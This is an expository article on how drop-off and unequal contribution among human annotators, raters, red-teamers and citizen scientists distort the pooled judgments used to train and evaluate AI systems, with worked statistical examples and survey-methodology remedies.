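# Attrition in human oversight pools, from sign-up to sustained contribution

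## The pools and the stages from sign-up to sustained contribution

AI developers rely on people to show their systems what a good answer looks like and to check how well the systems perform. An oversight pool is a group of people who do this by contributing ratings, attacks, forecasts or classifications. Some pools consist of a few dozen paid contractors, others of thousands of volunteers. In many pools, most people who sign up do little or leave early, and a small group does much of the work. Attrition is the loss of people between sign-up and sustained contribution.

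Aya, a volunteer project that gathered training data for language models over about a year, had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. They wrote prompts and answers in languages they spoke fluently, corrected one another's work and rated the results. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report that the average annotator contributed on five days. Activity was highest shortly after people joined and then declined, and only a small fraction took part for the whole year. The finished dataset holds 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, with an average of 24.75 annotators per language. That makes about 1,600 annotators if people are counted once for each language they worked in. Some worked in more than one, so at least about 46% of the registered users have no work in the dataset.

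At the other end, a few people did nearly all the work in some languages. For twelve languages the five most active annotators contributed every example, and for Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A model that learns to converse in Zulu from Aya alone therefore depends on one volunteer having understood the task. Not every contributor did. Singh and colleagues found one, with 3,684 submissions in three languages, who had been pasting in a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer.

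### How the judgments reach an AI system

Aya belongs, roughly, to feedback labelling, in which people write, compare or rate a model's answers. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then trained the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model scores answers that no contractor saw, the preferences of about 40 people influence far more than the answers they ranked. Some later pools are much larger. *Cultivating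 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each.

People also use ratings to evaluate finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, or for neither. The votes determine a public ranking, which people widely cite as a measure of quality, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had received around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, which works out to an average of fewer than three votes per user.

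Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave so that developers can record the faults and fix them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used its scores to filter replies and to train a safer assistant. After each conversation, the worker also rated how successful the attack had been, which gave a measure of how well each model resisted attack. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists several system cards, the reports that accompany its models, that describe their work.

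In crowd forecasting, people assign probabilities to future events. Organisers combine these forecasts and compare their accuracy with that of AI systems given the same questions. Here the human judgments serve mainly as a benchmark for the AI systems, and the people still forecasting when the questions close help to set it.

In citizen science, members of the public collect or analyse research data. For example, volunteers classify images of galaxies or wildlife, or transcribe handwriting. Researchers can use the classifications as labels to train a model that sorts the remaining images. Volunteer computing, in which people let a project use their computers' spare capacity, often counts as citizen science too. It involves no judgment, so its records can show how long people stay but not whether those who stay judge differently from those who leave.

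### Stages, and four ways of going missing

The path through a pool has up to five stages: sign-up, qualification, first task, return visit and sustained contribution. Qualification covers any test, trial or selection by the organiser. Some pools skip stages; a visitor to Chatbot Arena, for example, can vote without qualifying. *Citizen scientists* (Vanden Berghen, Vanermen and Vranken, 2024) reviews several other ways researchers have divided the path, from a simple split between initial and sustained participation to a "Nibble-and-Drop" framework with multiple exit points.

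People who are absent from the later stages may never have started. Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues found in *Quantifying online citizen science* (2023) that only 119,183 (22%) of the 533,322 accounts on Foldit, an online protein-folding puzzle game, had ever completed a puzzle. They warn that spam inflates such account numbers, so some of the accounts that never completed a puzzle did not belong to real people.

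Others are willing to work, but the organiser screens them out. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on which images people prefer for a given text prompt, required annotators to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs before they could begin. An entrance test like this may well improve the data, but because it rejects people for how they judge, it changes the mix of opinions in the pool by design. Losing people who were merely busy need not have that effect.

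Others leave by choice, sometimes gradually. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), volunteers labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotion and toxicity, but did fewer of the tasks that came later in the sequence. As a result, some tasks received fewer labels than others, and the designers suspect this introduced some bias in those tasks.

Finally, the organiser may end a person's work or discard their past work. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built a public collection of chatbot conversations, let its moderators delete every message from a given user (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). The project kept the deleted messages on file but left them out of the data it exported for training. Among paid platforms, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) mentions a labelling vendor that restricts new sign-ups, matches annotators with jobs, and lets them appeal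 against bad reviews and disciplinary action. An idle account with such a vendor may reflect a shortage of jobs more than a lack of interest. The developer also decides whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for design choices of this kind.

All four cases look the same in a log that records only activity, because the person has no further entries. There are other cases too. For example, Vanden Berghen and colleagues studied a Belgian project in which volunteers grew soybeans in their gardens, and some had to stop because the plants died.

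### Attrition from where?

Three measures recur in the evidence. Attrition is the loss of people between one stage and a later one. Retention is the share of a cohort (people who joined at the same time) that is still contributing after a stated time. An active contributor is someone who completed at least one task in a stated period, usually 30 days. Strasser and colleagues use 30 days, and by that standard Foldit had 465 active contributors in June 2021.

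An attrition rate means little unless its starting stage is stated. In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day red-teaming contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and 72 solved all 11. Attrition before full completion was therefore 86% measured from registration and 67% measured from the first solved challenge. Even the 67% figure understates the persistence of players who solved at least one challenge, because their median was ten. The paper calls only people who solved something "active", so it groups registrants who tried hard and failed with those who never took part.

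Counting from application overstates attrition when the organiser turns applicants away, as in the soybean project. Of the 5,335 people who applied, the researchers selected 1,200 to balance region, age, sex and level of education. Their analysis covers 809 of these, of whom 421 reached the final step and 388 dropped out, an attrition rate of 48%. Counted from application, the rate would appear to be 92%, but most of that is the 4,135 people whom the researchers turned away. The share of the 1,200 who finished could be anywhere from 35% to 68%, because the analysis omits 391 of them, some because their survey answers were incomplete or too uniform and some because their plants had died.

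### Leaving and concentration

Concentration is how unequally contributors divide the work. People often confuse it with attrition, but either can occur without the other. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, 56 contractors supplied the human data, and the top five provided around half of it. Those five could have done so by working more hours, even if nobody quit. Conversely, if 90 of 100 recruits leave after the training session and the other ten label 100 items each, attrition is 90% but the ten have divided the work evenly.

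The usual picture of concentration is the Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes. To draw it, one lines up the contributors from the least to the most active and plots the running share of people against the running share of work. Suppose that five people supply 100 labels between them:

| Contributor | Labels | Share of people so far | Share of labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 5% |
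| B | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| C | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| D | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| E | 60 | 100% | 100% |

If each of them had supplied 20 labels, the points would lie on the diagonal. Here the curve lies below it. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.25, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5. Equal contributions would give a coefficient of 0. If E had supplied all the labels, it would be 0.8, the maximum for five people. The maximum for *n* people is 1 − 1/*n*, which approaches 1 as the pool grows.

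Adding five people who signed up and did nothing raises the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.75, although nobody's labels have changed. Reports should therefore state whom a Gini coefficient covers, just as they should for an attrition rate. Strasser and colleagues include only people active within a 30-day window and still find values from 0.76 to 0.84 for three large citizen-science projects.

Many projects publish cruder figures. The 170 annotators of *Hotter and Colder* made 113.7 annotations each on average, but the median was 27.5, so a few people made far more than the rest. *3D Arena* (2025), an account of a public voting site for computer-generated 3D objects, reports that 61.6% of the site's 8,096 users cast ten votes or fewer and only 3.7% cast more than 50. It takes this as a sign that no small set of "super voters" dominates, but the inference is weak because the number of heavy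 users doesn't show how many votes they cast. Given the total of 123,243 votes, those 3.7% could have cast anything from about 12% to about 70% of them.

Under the "90-9-1" rule, a popular rule of thumb for unequal participation, 90% of an online community only look, 9% edit and 1% create. The rule counts onlookers together with contributors, and actual pools differ from it considerably. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of some 300 workers, or one in six, produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

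When people leave, the organiser nearly always has to recruit and train replacements or make do with fewer judgments. Good design can limit the disruption. Kilcher and colleagues split each OpenAssistant conversation into small single tasks, so that the work of a volunteer who left halfway through was still usable. This did not even out the contributions, and a small number of "power users" supplied much of the data. The project's own researchers think it likely that these users' values are over-represented. Participation counts are not enough to tell whether this is so, because it depends on how far the power users' judgments differ from everyone else's.

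Two studies that compared results with and without certain annotators suggest that the effect of losing annotators can vary widely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which had 46 expert graders and 933 reviews, restoring one excluded grader's 14 reviews moved the main measure from 72.4% to 72.3%. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on whether an item was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The comparison is uneven, since 14 reviews could hardly have changed the result much, and neither study's excluded annotators had chosen to leave. Evidence on attrition still needs to show when drop-off changes the judgment that reaches an AI system and when it changes only the cost of obtaining that judgment.

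## How drop-off changes a pooled judgment in theory

A little algebra shows how far drop-off changes a pooled judgment when the people who supply most of the labels disagree with those who supply few or none.

Suppose that *N* people sign up. Person *i* holds a view *y*ᵢ, for example 1 for "this answer is acceptable" and 0 for "it is not", and supplies *w*ᵢ labels. For anyone who leaves without supplying a label, *w*ᵢ is 0. The sign-up average, mean(*y*), counts each person once. Pooling the labels produces a contribution-weighted average, in which each person counts once per label:

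(sum of *w*ᵢ × *y*ᵢ) / (sum of *w*ᵢ) = mean(*wy*) / mean(*w*)

Subtracting the sign-up average leaves

(mean(*wy*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*y*)) / mean(*w*) = Cov(*w*, *y*) / mean(*w*)

because the numerator is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *y*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *w* divided by its mean is the coefficient of variation, CV(*w*). So

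pooled average − sign-up average = *r* × CV(*w*) × SD(*y*)

The correlation *r* measures how strongly the amount of work people do is related to their views, across everyone who signed up. Only *r* can be negative, so it sets the direction of the error. CV(*w*) measures how unequal the contributions are, counting leavers as zeros, so both attrition and concentration raise it. SD(*y*) measures how much the sign-ups disagree; for a yes-or-no view it is at most 0.5. The error is the product of these three terms, so it is zero if any of them is. A pool that has lost 95% of its members still gives the right average if *r* is zero or if everyone who signed up held the same view.

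Survey statisticians have worked out how a result changes when some people don't answer a questionnaire. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), gives each person a probability of responding. He shows that the expected bias is approximately the correlation between that probability and the view being measured, times the standard deviations of both, divided by the average response probability. Low response therefore allows bias but doesn't guarantee it. A survey with 60% response can be wrong by at most 0.8 standard deviations of the view. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 people chose to fill in, out of 12.8 million adults, the maximum was 8.6 standard deviations.

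*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) replaces the probabilities with what people actually did, which makes the formula exact. Meng calls *r* the "data defect correlation". In the simplest version, each person either responds or doesn't, and CV(*w*) becomes √((1 − *f*)/*f*), where *f* is the share who respond. The formula above is a second version, which allows unequal weights.

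Even a tiny *r* can greatly reduce accuracy when the population is large. Meng used a survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would have been no more accurate than a genuine random sample of about 400.

Meng could estimate *r* because the election revealed the true vote. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also points out that nobody can estimate *r* from the respondents alone, because they all responded. Oversight pools have no equivalent of the election result. Unless the organiser asked people something relevant at sign-up, the log records how many labels each person gave but not what the missing people thought.

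### A pool of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people sign up to compare chatbot answers to borderline requests. Half are cautious and always prefer the answer that declines. The other half are permissive and always prefer the answer that complies. Of the cautious people, 60% do a first task, and 30% of those stay on and supply 40 labels each. Of the permissive people, 80% do a first task, and 50% of those stay on and supply 100 labels each. For simplicity, this example ignores the few labels from people who start and then leave.

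| Stage | Cautious | Permissive | Permissive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | 500 people | 500 people | 50% |
| First task | 300 people | 400 people | 57% |
| Sustained contribution | 90 people | 200 people | 69% |
| Labels supplied | 3,600 labels | 20,000 labels | 85% |

The formula gives the same result. The average sign-up supplies 23.6 labels, with a standard deviation of 39.8, so CV(*w*) is 1.69. SD(*y*) is 0.5 and *r* is 0.41. The product of these three values is 0.347, and adding it to the original 0.5 gives 0.847.

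Each stage raises the odds in favour of the permissive answer, by a factor of 80/60 at the first task, 50/30 at retention and 100/40 when the stayers do their work. Together they raise the odds from 1 to about 5.6. On a natural logarithmic scale, the last step contributes 0.92 of the total of 1.71, and the two rounds of leaving contribute 0.80. Unequal output among the stayers therefore shifts the odds slightly more than attrition does. Counting each stayer once, or capping everyone at 40 labels, would reduce the permissive share from 85% to 69%, but neither would replace the people who left.

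The same log could also come from a pool with almost no distortion. If views were unrelated to who persisted, 710 of the 1,000 would still have left, the Gini coefficient across all sign-ups would still be 0.76, and the permissive share of the labels would probably be within a few points of 50%. Researchers can therefore use Gini values from activity logs only as a rough guide to how much a given correlation would matter. In a pool with this spread of work, each change of 0.1 in *r* moves the permissive share by about 8.4 percentage points. An organiser who can't measure *r* can try several plausible values, perhaps taken from an earlier project that recorded everyone's views.

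A reward model passes the distortion on to the AI system. Such models usually treat the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Fitted to one comparison from each sign-up, the model would learn a difference of 0 between complying and declining. Fitted to the pooled labels, it learns ln(20,000/3,600), or about 1.7, in favour of complying. A system trained only to maximise the score would comply whenever the difference is above zero, so even the 57% share at the first task would be enough to make it comply. If training also penalises large changes to the system, the effect is weaker and also depends on the size of the difference.

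### Precision is a separate problem

The 23,600 labels also look like more evidence than they are. Survey statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, which Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define as the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish. Von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, derives it in a few lines. If people's views are independent and equally variable, with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² × (sum of *w*²) / (sum of *w*)². An ordinary average of *n* people has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

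effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²) = *N* / (1 + CV(*w*)²)

For the pool of 1,000, this comes to 1,000/3.85, or about 260. Nearly all of the loss comes from people leaving, since the 290 who stayed would have given exactly 290 if they had all contributed equally. Their unequal output reduces precision by only another 30 people's worth, though it did more than half of the damage to the balance of views. The problem an organiser needs to fix may therefore depend on whether they want a balanced judgment or a precise one.

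The formula rests on strong assumptions. One is that all of a person's labels repeat a single view, which fits settled preferences better than tasks where people make independent mistakes on each item. Another is that everyone's views are equally variable. Von Davier advises against using the formula unless this is known to be true, and Kalton and colleagues note that unequal allocation can even improve precision when some groups vary more than others. If the busiest annotators are also the most consistent, the figure of 260 is too low.

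Above all, Kish's figure leaves out bias. With 260 effective people, the standard error of the permissive share is about 3 percentage points, but the actual error is 35 points, or 11 standard errors. Recruiting 10,000 people who behave the same way would cut the standard error to 1 point and leave the actual error at 35. The organiser would be much more confident in the same wrong answer, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

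*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll for the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) shows this pattern in real data by comparing one large survey with the results state by state. In states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors in Trump's share were within the range expected by chance. In the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, they exceeded ten standard errors. The errors for Kamala Harris followed the same pattern in some states, but less severely.

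Meng also uses "effective sample size" in a stricter sense, to mean the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error, including bias. By that measure, the 23,600 labels are about as accurate a guide to the sign-ups' views as asking two of them at random. A random 50 of the original 1,000, followed up until all had answered, would give a standard error of only about 7 points and no bias from drop-off. If an organiser wants to know what the sign-ups think, following up those 50 is a far better use of money than buying another 20,000 labels from the people who stayed.

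Some survey researchers dispute how much this framework can show. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an article that used the data defect correlation to criticise two large surveys, objects that the measure accounts only for sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as tracking trends. Both objections apply to oversight pools. The formula is algebraically correct, but it treats recorded views as accurate, and people misread instructions, answer carelessly and change their minds. A distortion that stays the same from month to month may also matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a model is improving.

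### When the task has a right answer

So far *y* has been a view, and the aim has been to represent the people who hold it, but the same formula applies if *y* is accuracy. Suppose the 500 people who persist like the permissive group label 90% of items correctly, and the 500 who persist like the cautious group label 60% correctly. Average accuracy is 75% at sign-up, 77% among those who do a first task, and 81% among those who stay, and about 85% of the pooled labels are correct. *r* and CV(*w*) are unchanged, but SD(*y*) is now 0.15, so the shift is 10 points instead of 35, and this time it is an improvement.

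The theory doesn't guarantee that the better workers stay. If skilled people leave for better-paid work and the less skilled stay instead, accuracy falls from 75% to about 65%. But the example shows why attrition can be good for a pool. When a question has a correct answer, an organiser should want the most accurate people to do most of the work. If the pool is meant to represent people, though, a group's views don't deserve extra weight just because its members had more free time or could better tolerate disturbing material.

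Many oversight tasks mix questions of fact with questions of value. An annotator who rates the harmfulness of an answer to a chemistry question may be judging both whether its instructions for making a weapon would work, which is a question of fact, and how much risk an assistant should accept in answering, which is partly a question of values. Selective attrition could then make the factual part of the rating more accurate but the value part less representative.

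Organisers can also mistake one kind of task for the other. When there is no answer key, they often measure quality by how often annotators agree with the majority. In the cautious and permissive pool, agreement with the permissive answer rises from 50% at sign-up to 85% in the pooled labels. This would look like a large gain in quality, but it happens only because most of the cautious annotators have left.

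### What leaving depends on

How well an organiser can correct for drop-off depends on why people left, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Data are missing completely at random if leaving is unrelated to anything measured. The pool then shrinks, but its average changes only by chance. Data are, confusingly, called missing at random if leaving depends only on characteristics known for everyone. For example, older people may leave more often than younger ones, as long as cautious and permissive people of the same age leave at the same rate. Data are missing not at random if leaving depends on people's views, even among those with the same recorded characteristics.

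Most methods for dealing with non-response assume that data are missing at random. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that this assumption often fails in practice, because the probability of responding still depends on the answer even after adjustment. A Statistics Canada article, *Estimating response probabilities*, describes a case in which the variable under study itself causes people not to respond. This could happen in an oversight pool, where people who find violent text disturbing may rate it as more harmful and, for the same reason, stop rating it.

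### Weighting the people who stayed

Inverse-probability weighting is meant to restore the original balance by having each person who stayed also represent similar people who left. If one in five people in a group stayed, each of them counts five times. Suppose that 300 of the 500 cautious people and 200 of the 500 permissive people are over 40, and that leaving depends only on age. If 20% of the over-40s and 40% of the younger people stay, 140 cautious and 160 permissive people remain, so the permissive share is 53%. Giving the over-40s a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 2.5 returns the share to 50%.

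In the main example, however, whether people left depended on their view. Across both early stages, 18% of the cautious and 40% of the permissive stayed. Suppose these rates were the same at every age. The stayers then include 54 cautious and 80 permissive people over 40, and 36 cautious and 120 permissive people under 40. Weighting by age makes the stayers' ages match those of the sign-ups, but it only moves the permissive share from 69.0% to 68.3%. An organiser could truthfully report that the weighted pool was "representative by age", even though the judgment would still be 18 points out.

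Peress (2010), in *Correcting for Survey Nonresponse Using Variable Response Propensity*, makes the same point about the weights that pollsters use for gender, race, income and region, which can correct only for traits whose distribution in the population is known. Peress instead uses signs of each respondent's reluctance, such as the number of phone calls it took to reach them. Similarly, the answers of annotators who needed several reminders might hint at what the people who never came back would have said. This inference depends on the two groups resembling each other, which the organiser can't check without reaching some of those who left.

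A better remedy is to ask everyone a few relevant questions at sign-up. If the organiser of the main example had recorded who was cautious, weighting the cautious stayers by 5.6 and the permissive ones by 2.5 would bring the share back to 50%. Weighting would reduce the effective sample size from 290, the number of stayers, to 248, a small loss for removing the whole error. The sign-up question has to capture whatever connects people's views to their leaving, but it need not match the later task exactly.

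Asking participants about themselves at the start of a study lets researchers compare the people they keep with those they exclude, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment, on whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, began with 3,988 records and ended with 1,290 people in the analysis. Most of the loss was deliberate, since the researchers excluded 1,828 people who hadn't described a conspiracy belief. They excluded only 38 for failing to give a final rating. Compared with the people excluded for lacking a conspiracy belief, those kept were less often Democrats (39% against 52%) and less often college graduates (55% against 61%), but did not differ significantly in age or trust in AI.

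Answers at sign-up can also help to predict who will leave. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, a review by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, describes a large US panel whose members could name a friend or relative who would know how to find them. Members who did so after their 2016 interview had a response rate in 2018 that was 18.5 percentage points higher than that of members who didn't. The reviewers don't know whether the contact details helped or whether cooperative people were more willing to give them. An organiser can use the pattern to estimate who is likely to leave without knowing the cause, but needs to know it when deciding whether to start asking for contact details.

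Weighting can't recover a group's views if nobody in the group stays. If one person stays, a large weight only makes that person's opinions count for more. Errors in the estimated probabilities of staying matter most when the probabilities are small. A person with an estimated 1% chance of staying gets a weight of 100, which is twice the correct weight if the true chance was 2%. Meng warns that such weights can dominate the average and that trimming them doesn't remove the underlying bias.

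### Bounds: how wrong could the answer be?

An organiser can work out the range of possible answers without relying on any account of why people left. Of the 1,000 sign-ups, 290 stayed, 200 of them permissive. If all 710 leavers were cautious, the permissive share at sign-up was 20%. If all were permissive, it was 91%. These worst-case bounds include the true share of 50%, but they are 71 points apart because 71% of the sign-ups left. The usual 95% confidence interval around the pooled 85% runs from about 80% to 89%, even with Kish's effective sample size, and excludes the true share.

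Keeping the labels of people who left early would narrow the bounds a good deal. Seven hundred people did a first task, and 400 of them were permissive, so one recorded judgment from each would put the permissive share at sign-up between 40% and 70%. Large pools often discard the work of people who did very little, perhaps because it seems too little to be useful, but one label from a person who left narrows the bounds more than the hundredth label from someone who stayed.

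Researchers comparing two randomly assigned groups can get much tighter bounds from a milder assumption, using a method called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee. Suppose that one version of a task drives more people away than another, and that nobody who would finish the harsher version would quit the gentler one. Then the gentler version's finishers include some people who would have quit the harsher one. The researcher can't identify these people but can estimate how many there are from the difference in completion rates. The researcher removes that many finishers from the top of the gentler version's results and compares the groups, then repeats the comparison with the same number removed from the bottom instead. The two comparisons bound the effect on people who would have finished whichever version they were assigned.

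In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US adults to one of four briefings or to no briefing, then asked them to rate how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was the gap between each person's average ratings of true and false claims. Of the 840 entrants in the attrition analysis, 91 abandoned the study, 74 of them before rating any claims. The two briefings that taught people about persuasion strategies were longer, and 85% of the people assigned to them finished, compared with 92% in the other three groups.

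Of the 169 people given the fullest briefing, 145 stayed, compared with 155 of the 169 given no briefing. To equalize the groups, the researchers trimmed ten people from the no-briefing group. Before trimming, the estimated benefit of the briefing was 0.23 points. Removing the ten people with the largest gaps raised the estimate to 0.43, and removing the ten with the smallest lowered it to 0.05. If the assumption behind the trimming holds, unequal dropout alone can't explain why the estimate was positive. Sampling error still can, because the 95% confidence interval for the bounds runs from −0.28 to 0.76.

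The narrow range from trimming depends mostly on the assumption that the longer briefing could only put people off. A worst-case calculation from the same figures, which lets each missing person have any gap from −6 to 6, puts the effect between about −1.3 and 1.4, a range more than six times as wide. The assumption is plausible, since many people left on the briefing pages, but someone bored by plain ratings might have stayed for the lesson. Guo and colleagues wanted to tighten the bounds further with demographic data but couldn't, because 86 of the 91 people who left had returned the study to the recruitment platform Prolific, which then hides their details.

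Trimming needs a comparison group, so it can't recover what the original members of a single pool would have thought. It is better suited to experiments that test ways to keep contributors. If higher pay keeps more annotators but their labels are less accurate, trimming can help show whether the pay made people careless or kept weaker workers who would otherwise have left.

### Learning, or the exit of weak performers?

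Accuracy often rises as a pool ages. Part of the rise may come from weak performers leaving, though organisers are tempted to credit training or experience. In the earlier pool, where half of the sign-ups are 90% accurate and half 60%, the 700 people who do a first task average 77%, counting each person once. The 290 who stay would average 81% even if none of them had learned anything. If each of them also improved by 2 points, the final average would be about 83%. The pool's average accuracy would then have risen by about 5.5 points, of which 2 came from learning.

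Tracking the same people separates the two:

total rise = (stayers' accuracy now − the same stayers' accuracy at the start) + (stayers' accuracy at the start − everyone's accuracy at the start)

The first bracketed expression is the improvement among people who stayed, here 2 points. The other 3.5 points or so come from the departure of those who left. The calculation needs an accuracy score for each person's first tasks and an identifier that links it to their later work. A chart of accuracy against the number of tasks completed looks like a learning curve but has the same flaw as the chart over time, because only people who stay reach their hundredth task. To avoid this, the organiser has to draw a separate line for each person, or one line for a fixed group who all completed that many tasks.

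Even then, the tasks at the start and the end must be equally hard. Luck can also distort the comparison. Suppose that everyone in a pool is 75% accurate and the organiser dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 14 of the first 20 items right. Those who pass will have averaged about 79% on the test, partly through luck, and will average 75% afterwards. They would seem to have got worse, although nobody had changed. The organiser can avoid this by measuring each person's starting accuracy on items that were not used to decide who stayed.

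Costello and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because they kept only people who rated their conspiracy belief at 50 or more out of 100, some of whom would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. In their second experiment they therefore had 203 people talk to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, to measure how far ratings moved without any argument against the conspiracy theory. An organiser testing a training course for annotators can do the same by giving the course to a random half of the pool and tracking both halves. If the course makes some people leave, the comparison will also need trimming.

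## Activity logs from volunteer computing and citizen science

Volunteer research projects keep some of the fullest records of how people join, work and leave. A typical log holds each person's username, sign-up date and the date of every task, and some logs span two decades. They include people who left after a minute and would never answer a questionnaire.

Strasser and colleagues assembled the largest collection of these logs from 16 online projects, each with more than 100,000 accounts. It covers over 14 million accounts and 2 billion tasks between 1999 and June 2021. The projects involve three kinds of work. In computing projects, volunteers' computers process scientific data. The most popular was SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. In analysing projects, people classify images, transcribe texts or solve puzzles, mostly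 on the website Zooniverse. In sensing projects, people report what they observe in nature, such as birds on eBird or plants and animals on iNaturalist.

### How many are still active

| Projects | People who had ever contributed | Active in June 2021 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6,396,956 | 71,188 | 1.1% |
| Analysing | 2,964,079 | 22,541 | 0.8% |
| Sensing | 4,814,466 | 665,466 | 13.8% |
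| of which iNaturalist | 4,118,955 | 323,476 | 7.9% |
| of which eBird | 695,511 | 341,990 | 49.2% |

The totals exclude accounts that never completed a task. Including them would lower Foldit's active share, for example, from 0.4% to under 0.1%.

The share of past contributors who are active now, shown in the last column, depends on when people joined as well as on how long they stay, so it doesn't establish that birdwatchers are far more loyal than people who classify galaxies. Suppose that two platforms each lose half of their remaining members every year, and that both have attracted 150,000 people over four years, but yearly sign-ups have been growing on one and shrinking on the other. The platform with growing sign-ups will have a larger share of its contributors still active, because more of them joined recently.

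| Joined | Still active | Growing platform: joined | Growing platform: active | Shrinking platform: joined | Shrinking platform: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ago | 50% | 80,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 years ago | 25% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 years ago | 12.5% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 years ago | 6.25% | 10,000 | 625 | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 150,000 | 53,125 (35%) | 150,000 | 20,000 (13%) |

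Retention is identical, yet the growing platform's active share is more than twice as high.

The real projects differ in the same way. The sensing projects had 1.4 million users in 2019 and over 4.8 million by June 2021, so about 70% of their users had joined within the previous two and a half years. SETI@home gained its first million accounts within six months of its launch in 1999, then grew more slowly. SETI@home closed in 2020, so its volunteers could count as active in June 2021 only if they had moved to another project. The season also matters, because June is one of the busiest months for recording wildlife.

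A change in the denominator can also distort a trend. Most volunteer-computing projects run on software called BOINC. Jones (2014), in *Computer sharing loses momentum*, reported that BOINC projects had 245,000 active users among 2.7 million registrants, or 9%. The 1.1% for 2021 suggests that the active share fell by almost 90% in seven years, but the number of active users fell by only about 70%. The rest of the apparent drop comes from the larger number of registrants counted in 2021, which probably includes people who joined SETI@home before it moved to BOINC in 2005.

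### Following people from the day they joined

The logs that Strasser and colleagues collected give a rough measure of retention. Fewer than half of the people who signed up and completed at least one task were still active a year later.

Researchers divided SETI@home's active users each month by the year they had joined. *SETI@home* (2025), the project team's own technical account, reports a peak of about one million active participants. Numbers then declined gradually as media coverage faded, but the active users' combined years on the project stayed roughly constant until around 2013, because those who remained gained a year of experience every year. A project can therefore shrink for more than a decade without losing collective experience. On SETI@home that experience was mostly skill at getting more work out of a computer, whereas in a project that classifies images it would include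 being better at spotting unusual cases.

The most detailed retention study covers CoCoRaHS, a network whose volunteers empty a rain gauge every day and report how much fell. *CoCoRaHS* (2015), a conference presentation, reports that over 36,000 people had made a first observation in 16 years and that over 19,000, about half, were still active. That share is similar to eBird's, but the network usually treats people as inactive only after a year without a report, so the 30-day definition would probably give a lower figure.

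Researchers studied how long these volunteers stay with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method accounts for people who are still active when the data end, for whom the log shows only a minimum length of stay. Suppose that 100 people join and 60 leave in the first year. Of the 40 who remain, 10 joined too recently for the log to cover their second year, and 15 of the other 30 leave during that year. Half of those 30 stay, so the estimated two-year retention is 40% × 50% = 20%. Counting the 10 recent joiners as leavers would give 15%, and excluding them from the whole calculation would give 17%.

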